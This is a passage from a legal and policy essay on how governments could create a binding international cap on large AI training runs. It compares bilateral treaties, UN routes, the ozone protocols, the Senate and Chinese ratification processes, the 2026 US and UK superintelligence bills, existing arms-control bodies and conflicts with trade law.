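A treaty between the United States and China would probably be the quickest binding option. Two delegations can bargain in private, and the treaty can take effect on the day the two countries exchange ratifications. Washington and Moscow negotiated the first two agreements in the table, which limited missile defences and long-range nuclear weapons, in similar two-party talks.

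The United States and China have never signed a bilateral treaty limiting their weapons, and China has long refused to join US-Russian nuclear talks on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller. That argument would carry less weight in AI, where the two countries are more evenly matched. Disputes over other issues are more likely to obstruct an agreement. In July 2024 China suspended arms-control consultations with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. President Carter signed SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty on nuclear missiles and bombers, after nearly seven years of negotiation, but asked the Senate to shelve it six months later because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan.

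A two-party treaty would also leave out the countries that make the hardware. Taiwanese factories produce most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands would have to report anything. Scher and colleagues expect a US-Chinese coalition to bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by sanctioning reluctant states. That seems right for most countries, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, although both superpowers wanted it to be universal.

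### A treaty open to every state

Multilateral arms treaties used to come from the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva. It negotiated the CWC and most of the test-ban treaty. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and it has not produced a treaty since 1996. Pakistan has blocked talks on ending the production of nuclear-weapon material for most of the years since 2009.

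States can get around a single objector through the UN General Assembly, which can call a negotiating conference by vote. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority of those voting on important questions, such as recommendations on peace and security, and a simple majority on the rest. In December 2016, 113 states voted to open talks on banning nuclear weapons, 35 voted against and 13 abstained, which was enough under either rule. The United States voted no and China abstained. The conference could also adopt its text by vote. In July 2017, after about four weeks of meetings, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with only the Netherlands against. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, after its fiftieth ratification.

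None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in negotiating the treaty, and none has joined it since. The treaty also has no inspectorate. Its parties keep whatever agreements they already had with the IAEA, and they have yet to choose the authority that would check a nuclear-armed state's disarmament. Supporters argue that the treaty stigmatises nuclear weapons and will shift opinion over time. That may happen, but no government has yet given up a warhead because of the treaty. The Assembly could produce a training cap just as quickly, but without the United States and China, the cap would mostly restrain countries that couldn't exceed it anyway.

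The Assembly would be more useful at the end of the process. India blocked the test-ban text in Geneva in 1996, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. Both times supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. If Washington and Beijing had already agreed on a cap and a third country tried to block it, they could take it to the Assembly too.

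An open treaty would also need an arrangement for Taiwan, which is not a UN member and China would not accept as a party. The IAEA has handled this problem since the 1970s by inspecting Taiwan's reactors under an agreement that includes the United States. Taiwan's chip factories would need a similar arrangement.

### Whose ratification counts

The drafters of the test-ban treaty wanted every country that might build a bomb to join before anyone was bound. They listed the 44 states that had taken part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, and required all of them to ratify, which gave each one a veto. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty is still not in force, although more than 170 states have ratified it.

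The treaty has had some effect even without entering into force. A preparatory commission in Vienna runs a network of about 300 monitoring stations, and in the quarter-century after 1998 only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device. But no state can demand the on-site inspections the treaty provides for until it enters into force. A training cap would depend on inspections from the first day, so failing to enter into force would weaken it much more.

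A cap would achieve little without the United States and China, so the treaty should not enter into force until both have ratified it. If the rule required only a certain number of ratifications, the treaty could take effect without either, as the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons did. The NPT offers a better model. It required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 other states, and it was in force within two years, although France and China stayed out until 1992. The drafters of a cap could name both the United States and China and require a modest number of other ratifications. Each additional named state could block entry into force, which is a reason not to name the chip-making countries too.

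Even if only the United States and China had to ratify the agreement before it took effect, each could wait for the other, as China seems to have done with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A simple remedy is for both to deposit their ratifications together. They did this with the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect, when both had reason to want to be founding members.

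### The ozone model

A framework convention lets governments start cooperating before they agree on limits. In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to share research and cooperate but did not restrict any chemical. The United States and several other countries wanted to ban chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, the European Community preferred to cap production capacity, and the negotiators left the dispute for later. Two months later, British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

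The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It required its parties to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the century. It could take effect only after at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified, so the large users had to join and no small user could block it. Drafters of a training cap could weight ratifications by computing capacity in the same way. But one country may hold so large a share that the treaty could take effect without the other leading country, so the drafters would still have to name that country as a required ratifier.

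The protocol's most useful feature for a cap is its procedure for changing the numbers:

1. Expert panels review the science at least every four years.
2. A party proposes a new limit at least six months before a meeting.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the limit, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
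4. Six months after formal notice, the new limit binds every party, including any that voted against it. No parliament has to ratify it.

In 1990 the parties used this procedure to turn the 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. They have always reached consensus and never had to vote. The procedure applies only to chemicals already on the list. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

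A FLOP threshold is much like a CFC quota, a number in an annex that the parties can tighten as they learn more. New limits on research would be more like adding a new chemical. The difficulty is speed, since steps 2 and 4 alone take a year. In that time, the computation needed for a given result would fall to a third of its current level by the MIRI draft's estimate and to a tenth by Epoch AI's. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think regulators should revise thresholds as often as "every couple of months". Miotti's treaty has the parties review theirs in Geneva at least once a year. Scher and colleagues would limit the number of states that must consent to a change, which is faster but means the other states have to accept limits they did not set.

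American law complicates automatic adjustment. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that American courts could not enforce a later decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. Congress had already provided for changes to the phase-out dates in the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the domestic schedule whenever the protocol's schedule gets faster. A statute on training runs should probably include a similar clause.

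The greater danger is that governments sign the framework and stop there. Even in the successful ozone case, the first limits took effect four years and three months after governments signed the convention. If efficiency tripled every year, the computation needed for a given result would fall about a hundredfold in that time. Governments signed the climate framework convention in 1992, but the limits in its Kyoto Protocol applied only from 2008, and the United States never ratified the protocol. The ozone negotiators were also unusually lucky, because only a few companies made CFCs and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. The companies that train large AI models are also few, but they have no substitute to sell.

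Some researchers still prefer a framework convention for AI. Scholefield and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others for one with two levels of risk. Only a joint international laboratory would be allowed to develop models above the "tolerable" level, and nobody would be allowed to develop models above the "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed. Both levels would still need numerical definitions, which governments find hard to agree on.

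### Promises without a treaty

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take battlefield nuclear weapons off its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar pledges eight days later. Over the following years the two sides removed thousands of warheads from service without a joint text or ratification. American officials have since complained that Russia did not carry out everything it promised, but nobody can settle the question because there were no inspections.

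Both leaders were giving up weapons they saw as a liability. Bush feared that a collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its warheads, and the American army had little use for nuclear artillery once the Warsaw Pact was gone. A government that stops a large training run gives up something it wants, so the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 may be a better comparison. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that November without a treaty. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume. It tested a bomb on 1 September and, within two months, the largest one ever tested. It had evidently prepared during the moratorium. An AI developer could likewise keep its data, code and chips ready to resume training once a promise lapsed.

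A political commitment could still be useful as a stopgap. Trump and Xi could announce a six-month halt to the largest training runs while their officials negotiated, and neither would need a vote at home. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report significant non-binding agreements to Congress, but Congress does not have to approve them. A president can also leave a political commitment on his own authority, as Trump did with the 2015 Iran deal.

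### Approval in Washington and Beijing

If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty. The Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and a convention on the rights of disabled people failed in 2012 even though 61 senators voted for it. The Senate approved New START by 71 to 26 and the CWC by 74 to 26, but attached 28 conditions to the CWC.

The president can instead ask both houses to approve an agreement by ordinary legislation. This takes a majority in the House and, because of the filibuster, usually 60 votes in the Senate. Under international law, the agreement binds the country as firmly as a treaty would. Presidents use this route mostly for trade, but Richard Nixon used it in 1972 for the SALT I interim agreement, which froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers for five years. On the same day, he signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which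 was meant to last and which he sent to the Senate as a treaty. Congress approved the interim agreement but asked that any later treaty not leave the United States with smaller forces than the Soviet Union. A training cap that expired after a few years would fit this precedent fairly well. Many senators would still object, because the Senate has repeatedly declared that significant arms limits should come to it as treaties.

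A US president might also try to act alone, but the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars action that would oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or further legislation. The bar covers action taken under an act of Congress, so a president who relied only on constitutional powers might argue that it does not apply.

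It is unclear whether a cap on civilian computing would count as arms control under this act, which does not define armaments. A chatbot trained by a private company is not an armament in any ordinary sense, and the United States controls exports of AI chips as goods with both civilian and military uses, not as munitions. But armed forces already use AI models for intelligence and targeting, and Trump talks about AI as a contest between powers. At the UN in September he predicted that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

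Whether the act applies probably depends on whether the cap covers the military. Miotti's draft explicitly covers it, and a promise that the Pentagon will never train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP looks like a militarily significant limit. A cap on companies alone would have a good chance of falling outside the act, but it would let either government train models above the cap in a defence laboratory, which the other would never accept. Courts are unlikely to settle this. When senators sued President Carter in 1979 for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court had the case dismissed. In practice, Congress would have to enforce the act by refusing to provide money or pass legislation.

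The president would need that legislation in any case. An executive agreement cannot create a crime, and no existing statute clearly lets the government forbid a company from training a model on its own computers. Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, but only required companies to report.

China's procedure has fewer public hurdles. Under a 1990 law, the State Council, China's cabinet, sends important treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. If the committee approves a treaty, the president ratifies it. The State Council can approve lesser agreements itself. The Communist Party's leaders make the real decision beforehand, so they can get a treaty approved quickly or delay it indefinitely. The government sent the test-ban treaty to the legislature about 25 years ago, and the committee has never approved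 it.

### Turning the treaty into domestic law

The United States became a party to the CWC in April 1997, but Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act only in October 1998, and international inspectors did not start visiting American chemical companies until 2000. The act makes it a crime to develop, possess or use a chemical weapon. Congress also used it to weaken the treaty, by letting the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security and by barring samples taken in the United States from leaving the country for analysis. If Congress treated a training cap the same way, a president could refuse inspectors access to any data centre on national security grounds, and China would presumably reserve the same right.

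The act's broad wording led to *Bond v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2014. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, had learned that her friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She spread irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and the friend burned her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons law. All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction. Six held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover a local assault of this kind. The other three thought the law did cover it and was unconstitutional for that reason. The majority left in place *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 ruling that a treaty can support federal legislation Congress could not otherwise pass.

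A law on training runs would have a firmer legal basis, since Congress can regulate large data centres as interstate commerce without relying on the treaty. After *Bond*, if Congress wants to punish a hobbyist with 17 H100s, it should write that plainly in the law. A numerical cap helps because a defendant can know in advance whether a run exceeds it. The limits on research in the MIRI draft would be harder to write, and they would also have to comply with the constitutional protection of free speech, which no treaty can override.

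Chip owners would ask for compensation. The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2015 case about raisins that this covers movable goods as well as land. If the government seized chips or had them destroyed, it would usually owe their value, and the chips in American data centres are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If it only restricted how chips were used, courts would weigh the owner's loss against the purpose of the rule. Most owners would probably lose, because the MIRI plan would let them go on running existing models. The plan's requirement that owners move their chips to monitored sites falls between a seizure and a restriction on use.

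Stationing inspectors permanently in data centres could also count as taking the owners' property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter the land. The Court made an exception for reasonable inspections required as a condition of a licence. Congress could use that exception by licensing large data centres, although a permanent presence would stretch the idea of an inspection. The chemical weapons law offers a more modest safeguard by letting owners sue the US government if international inspectors take their property.

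### The American and British bills

Two bills introduced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence at home and commit their governments to seek a ban abroad. The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. According to the sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls, so that nobody develops superintelligence "anywhere in the world". Roll Call reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department on such agreements.

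This instruction from Congress is a weak mandate to negotiate, because presidents control diplomacy and tend to treat such instructions as advice. It also does not approve in advance any agreement that results. If Congress wanted a future cap on AI training not to need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, it could add a clause authorising the president to conclude an agreement within stated limits.

The bill bans superintelligence, which its sponsors define by what a system can do, rather than capping training. The ban extends to any system with a "precursor" trait. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that one such trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, which the sponsors themselves attribute to today's models. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. After *Bond*, a court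 might well read such wording narrowly. In an international agreement, Washington and Beijing could argue indefinitely about whether a given model had a precursor trait.

According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The history of ozone regulation offers some support for acting before there is an agreement. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, seven years before the ozone convention, and American producers later had a reason to want the same limits on their foreign competitors. But spray cans had cheap alternatives. MIRI estimates that a Chinese company is perhaps six months behind, so the United States would have to turn a domestic pause into an international agreement very fast.

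In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar wants to follow it with a "skinny bill" against AI that designs better AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

The British bill goes a little further toward creating the records that an agreement would need. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September. One of the three purposes in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is "to secure demonstrable progress towards an international agreement" that would prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors. A purpose clause mainly guides how courts read the rest of an act, so on its own it would not force ministers to negotiate.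 Ministers would, however, have to list computing power as a monitored resource, and the providers they designated would keep registers of their customers, the amounts supplied and the known purposes. Britain could later give these records to an international inspectorate. If someone were convicted of developing superintelligence, the court would have to order the forfeiture of the hardware and the model.

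More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, have asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency next year to seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill is not the right approach. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

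## Using an existing treaty or UN body

Governments could also try to attach a training cap to an existing treaty or institution, which would already have members, staff and rules of procedure. They would still have to win ratifications, because a new protocol binds only the states that ratify it, however many belong to the parent treaty. The UN Security Council is the exception, since it can impose duties on states that never agreed to them.

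A suitable host for limits on AI training would have authority over both civilian and military training, and its members would include the United States and China. They could adopt a limit, and later lower it, without giving every government a veto. The host would also have inspectors or the power to appoint them. No existing body meets all four conditions, and most fail the first.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

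Governments already discuss AI in war under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It is a framework convention with five protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include the United States, China and Russia.

Governments agreed to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), before the weapons had come into general use, which is an encouraging precedent for limits on AI training. But the protocol only forbids armies to use the weapons and governments to transfer them, so anyone may still develop and build them. Much of the CCW works this way because it grew out of the laws of war, whereas a training cap would forbid work that companies do in peacetime. The convention also has no inspectorate, and it provides for new protocols only on further categories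 of conventional weapons. It would be hard to describe a chatbot as a conventional weapon.

The parties take decisions by consensus, and their Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, was a good test of what consensus allows. They have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, since 2014. In September their expert group adopted a report by consensus, and more than 70 states said they were willing to start negotiating a binding instrument, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

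Most of the states present backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for an advocacy group, but the account is detailed. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". During Friday night, the supporters gave up the word "protocol" in stages. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

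The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States had preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. Even if that is right, a training cap would probably make less progress, because it is further from the convention's subject and would require the leading AI powers to give up more.

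Frustrated majorities have negotiated outside the CCW before. After it failed to ban landmines in 1996, supporters of a ban concluded their own treaty in Ottawa the following year, without the United States, Russia or China. Løvold thinks states serious about limiting autonomous weapons will now have to go elsewhere too. A training cap negotiated outside the CCW would achieve little unless both the United States and China joined.

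### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Japan and nine other non-members helped negotiate it, but China did not.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from members of the Council of Europe, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. Twenty states have signed it, including the United States and Britain, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) listed no others by late November. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four remaining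 ratifications must come from members. China could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every existing party agreed to invite it.

At first glance the convention's subject looks wide enough for a cap. It covers activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems, and in its official commentary the Council of Europe (2024) gives model building as an example. The exclusions in Article 3, whose text is in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), remove most of what a cap would need:

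- **National defence.** The convention does not cover it at all. The European Commission (2025) traces this exclusion to the Council of Europe's own Statute, so a protocol could not easily undo it.
- **National security.** A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although they must still comply with international law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption" and notes that it does not depend on who carries out the activity. A company working for an intelligence agency could therefore benefit from it.
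- **Research and development.** The convention does not apply to systems that nobody has yet made available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The research exclusion is the most damaging, because developers train a model before they release it. The exception for testing seems to have been written for trials that affect people, such as testing a facial-recognition system on a crowd. A government might argue that the exception also covers a very dangerous training run because the run threatens the right to life, but a cap meant to prevent a model from being created should not depend on that argument.

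The convention requires each party to consider a moratorium or ban on certain *uses* of AI that the party itself judges incompatible with human rights. Each party also decides how to deal with private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

Supporters of a cap could still use the convention to exchange information. Its parties are to share what they learn about significant risks, including those that arise in research, despite the research exclusion. They must also report on their own compliance within two years of joining, though nobody would inspect them.

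### The IAEA and a possible sister agency

The IAEA has the inspectors that the CCW and the European convention lack, but its Statute, in force since 1957, confines it to atomic energy. It may apply safeguards to a state's activities in that field if the state asks, but it would have no authority over AI chips, even in a data centre beside a reactor it inspects.

Members could amend the Statute, but this requires a two-thirds majority at the General Conference and then formal acceptance by two-thirds of the roughly 180 members. In 1999 the conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Agency's board from 35 seats to 43. More than 25 years later, too few governments have accepted it, and they would be unlikely to accept an amendment on AI chips any faster.

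Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, also point to a technical obstacle. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check. Under one US-Soviet treaty, for example, they counted neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. AI has no comparable test that predicts harmful outcomes, which is a serious problem for any treaty that relies on judging whether a model is safe. It matters less for a training cap, because inspectors would mainly count chips and operations. However, nuclear inspectors have no special skill in that either.

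A sister agency for AI could copy the IAEA's design, with a technical staff, a board that can decide most matters by majority vote and a right to report violations to the Security Council. It would need its own treaty. The IAEA's history suggests that governments could set up such an agency before they agreed on a cap. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it began work in 1957, eleven years before governments signed the NPT. An AI agency could start by registering chips in willing countries and take on a cap later.

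Some drafters want an international body to train models as well as inspect them. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft by Tolga Bilge under which only a joint laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and a plan by Miotti and Wasil for a similar monopoly above 10²⁴. The IAEA is a poor precedent for this because it never owned the world's dangerous nuclear plants. The United States proposed in 1946 that an international authority own or control such plants, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

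### The weapons conventions

The NPT, BWC and CWC each have about 190 parties, including the United States and China. They cover nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which are among the worst things people might make with the help of an AI model. The CWC bans nerve agents whether a chemist or a computer designed them, but that ban does not extend to training the model.

In 2021, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, took a model built to find safe drugs and made it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Making VX as a weapon would have violated the Chemical Weapons Convention, but training the model and running it for this demonstration did not. The training also used far less computation than any proposed cap.

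The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on developing chemical weapons could apply to a government that trained a model specifically to design them. The treaty also forbids parties to assist anyone "in any way" in a banned activity. Lawyers could argue that this covers knowingly giving a helpful model to a group that wants to make poison gas. That argument is much weaker for a general-purpose model with some knowledge of chemistry, and it concerns what people do with a model after training.

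Extending these treaties to cover AI training would be about as hard as writing a new one. A single party can defeat an amendment to the CWC by voting against it. An amendment to the NPT needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board. The CWC's inspectors have some experience with private industry, but they are trained to inspect chemical plants.

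### The Security Council and Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council has five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China), each of which can veto a decision, and ten members elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all 193 UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council usually directs these at a particular country or group, for example through sanctions, but in April 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which set a general rule on weapons for every state.

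That February the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed on television to supplying nuclear technology abroad. His network had ordered centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia. The existing treaties dealt mainly with what governments did, and many countries had few laws to stop a private supplier. President George W. Bush had asked the Council for a resolution the previous September, so the process took about seven months, far less than most open treaties take.

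The Council had to complete these steps:

1. It found a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter. The threat was the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them.
2. It chose binding measures short of force, which Article 41 allows, and wrote them as decisions that "all States shall" carry out.
3. It voted. A resolution of this kind needs nine votes in favour and no vote against by a permanent member. An abstention does not count as a veto. Resolution 1540 passed by 15 votes to none.
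4. It set up a committee of all fifteen Council members to collect reports.

The duties took effect without ratification. States must not support non-state groups that try to obtain the weapons, and they must pass and enforce laws against such attempts. They must also account for sensitive materials, keep them secure and control their export. The reporting rule is weaker, because the Council only "calls upon" states to send a first report within six months.

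### Legislating for the world

Many governments objected before the vote. India warned that the Council was taking on a law-making role that the Charter had not given it, and Pakistan, then an elected member, argued that fifteen states should not legislate for the world. On this view, the Council may respond to a particular crisis, but a general rule with no end date is legislation, which requires states' consent. Critics also noted that the five permanent members all had nuclear weapons and had added no new duty to disarm to the text.

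The Council's defenders replied that Article 39 does not limit it to a single country or crisis, and that Article 41 gives examples of the measures it may take, not a complete list. The Council had already imposed general duties in September 2001, when it required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. A treaty would have taken years and left gaps wherever a state declined to join. Resolution 1540 also lets each country write its own laws. Its sponsors changed the text after hearing from governments outside the Council, and Pakistan eventually voted for it.

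I don't consider the legal question closed, but the reply has largely prevailed in practice, because states have acted on the resolution for more than twenty years. The reply is less persuasive for AI. In 2004 no government defended giving nuclear weapons to terrorists, and three widely accepted treaties already restricted the weapons, so the Council was filling a gap in an established rule. Training large models is a lawful business that many governments subsidise, so a resolution on it would also have to create the underlying rule.

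### How states complied

By April 2006, about eighteen months after the deadline, 129 states had sent a first report and 62 had not. More than 180 have now reported, though North Korea never has. The committee and its small group of experts use these reports to record which laws each country has, and arrange help for governments that ask for it. The committee does not investigate violations or punish anyone, and its experts visit only by invitation.

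Some governments changed their laws. Pakistan passed an export-control act in September 2004, and India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005, a year after criticising the resolution. Malaysia, where the Khan network had its parts made, adopted a comprehensive law on strategic exports only in 2010. All three also faced American pressure, so the resolution was only part of the reason. Progress has been slowest in areas such as securing biological materials, where many governments lack money and trained staff. Most importantly, counting reports and statutes reveals little about whether officials enforce the laws.

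### A resolution on large training runs

The Security Council could probably find that some AI training threatens the peace. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, so the threat need not be a weapon or a war. But its members would still have to agree. In 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution treating climate change as a security risk, and at the Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, a Russian diplomat questioned whether enough was known about AI to discuss it as a source of instability. Russia could block a Council resolution on AI training even though it is not a leading AI developer, while a treaty between the United States and China would not need its support.

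If it passed, the resolution could require every state to license large training runs, register large chip clusters and control chip exports. This would be most useful against havens, because a company could not escape its own country's cap by moving to a state that had stayed out of the treaty. That state would have the same duty to stop it. The resolution would also apply while a slower treaty awaited ratification.

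Copying the wording of Resolution 1540 would leave a large gap. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Under that definition, a laboratory with a government licence could train a model of any size, and so could the government itself. The Security Council could write a broader rule that also bound states, as its sanctions resolutions do, but a permanent member that broke the rule could veto any response. The cap would therefore bind a country such as Brazil much more firmly than the United States or China, where most of the largest training runs take place.

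Choosing and updating a compute threshold would also be difficult. Scholefield and colleagues record proposed thresholds for regulation of 10²³ FLOP in Bilge's draft and 10²⁵ in PauseAI's, a hundredfold difference. To change its threshold later, the Council would have to pass another resolution or leave changes to a committee, much as a sanctions committee updates the lists of goods forbidden to North Korea. Such committees work by consensus, so any of the fifteen members could block a change to an outdated threshold. The Council could instead write into the original resolution a threshold that falls each year, say by a factor of three. But if that schedule turned out to be wrong, any permanent member could veto a correction.

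The Security Council could legally order inspections, but this is politically unlikely. It created an inspectorate for Iraq in 1991, after Iraq lost a war, whereas the permanent members would have to agree to similar inspections at home. Resolution 1540 has no inspectors, and a training cap that relied on national reports would leave the United States and China uncertain about each other's largest training runs.

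A Security Council resolution would still need domestic law to back it. American courts generally do not enforce Council decisions without legislation. The United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the president carry out Council sanctions by restricting dealings with foreign countries and their nationals. That power would help with limits on chip exports, but not with limits on an American company's training run in the United States.

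For these reasons a resolution would work best if it extended an agreement that the United States and China had already made. The Council did something like this in July 2015, when it unanimously endorsed the Iran nuclear deal six days after negotiators finished it. Washington and Beijing could agree on the cap and inspect each other under their own treaty, then ask the Council to require other states to pass matching laws. The resolution would still need votes from seven other members and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. Without a US-China agreement, it would have little chance of passing, because the Trump administration rejects global regulation of AI and could veto it.

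### The hosts compared

The entries on decisions describe how each host could adopt or extend a rule to cover training.

| Host | Does its subject reach AI training? | Who belongs? | How does it decide? | Could it inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | At most, training for use in weapons | 128 parties, including the US, China and Russia | Consensus | No inspectorate |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Hardly; it leaves out defence and most research before release | Only the EU has ratified; the US has signed, China has not | All parties must accept an amendment | No; parties report on themselves |
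| IAEA | No, only atomic energy | About 180 states, including the US and China | Two-thirds vote, then acceptance by two-thirds of members | Yes, but only nuclear activity |
| NPT | No | About 190 parties, including the US and China | Majority that includes the five nuclear-weapon states and parties on the IAEA board | Through the IAEA, for nuclear material |
| BWC | Only work aimed at biological weapons | Almost 190 parties, including the US and China | Consensus in practice | No inspectorate |
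| CWC | Only work aimed at chemical weapons | 193 parties, including the US and China | One vote against defeats an amendment | Yes, but its inspectors know chemical sites |
| Security Council resolution | Yes, if the Council finds a threat to the peace | Binds all 193 UN members | Nine of fifteen votes and no veto | Only if the Council created an inspectorate |

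## Conflicts with trade, investment and human-rights law

A state that joined a training cap would still have to honour its older treaties, and the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues could conflict with several of them. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties, but World Trade Organization (WTO) rules forbid most export bans. Parties might also have to switch off data centres owned by foreign investors, and they would forbid researchers to publish some of their work. The draft has no clause on conflicts with other treaties, so the general rules of international law would apply to any conflict.

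### Which treaty prevails

Lawyers first try to read two treaties so that they don't conflict. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, did this in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, finding that rules on the same issue should, where possible, be read as a single set of compatible obligations. A specialised treaty displaces other law only if the two are actually inconsistent or its parties meant it to. Drafters who want a cap on AI training to override trade rules should therefore say so in the treaty.

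If a conflict remains, the answer under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties depends on who has joined what. Between two states that belong to both treaties, the later one governs. Between a state that belongs to both and a state that belongs to only one, the treaty they share governs. If the United States and Japan joined the cap, its export rules would replace conflicting WTO rules between them. If Brazil stayed out, the United States would still owe Brazil everything it had promised at the WTO. (The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts most of its rules as customary law.)

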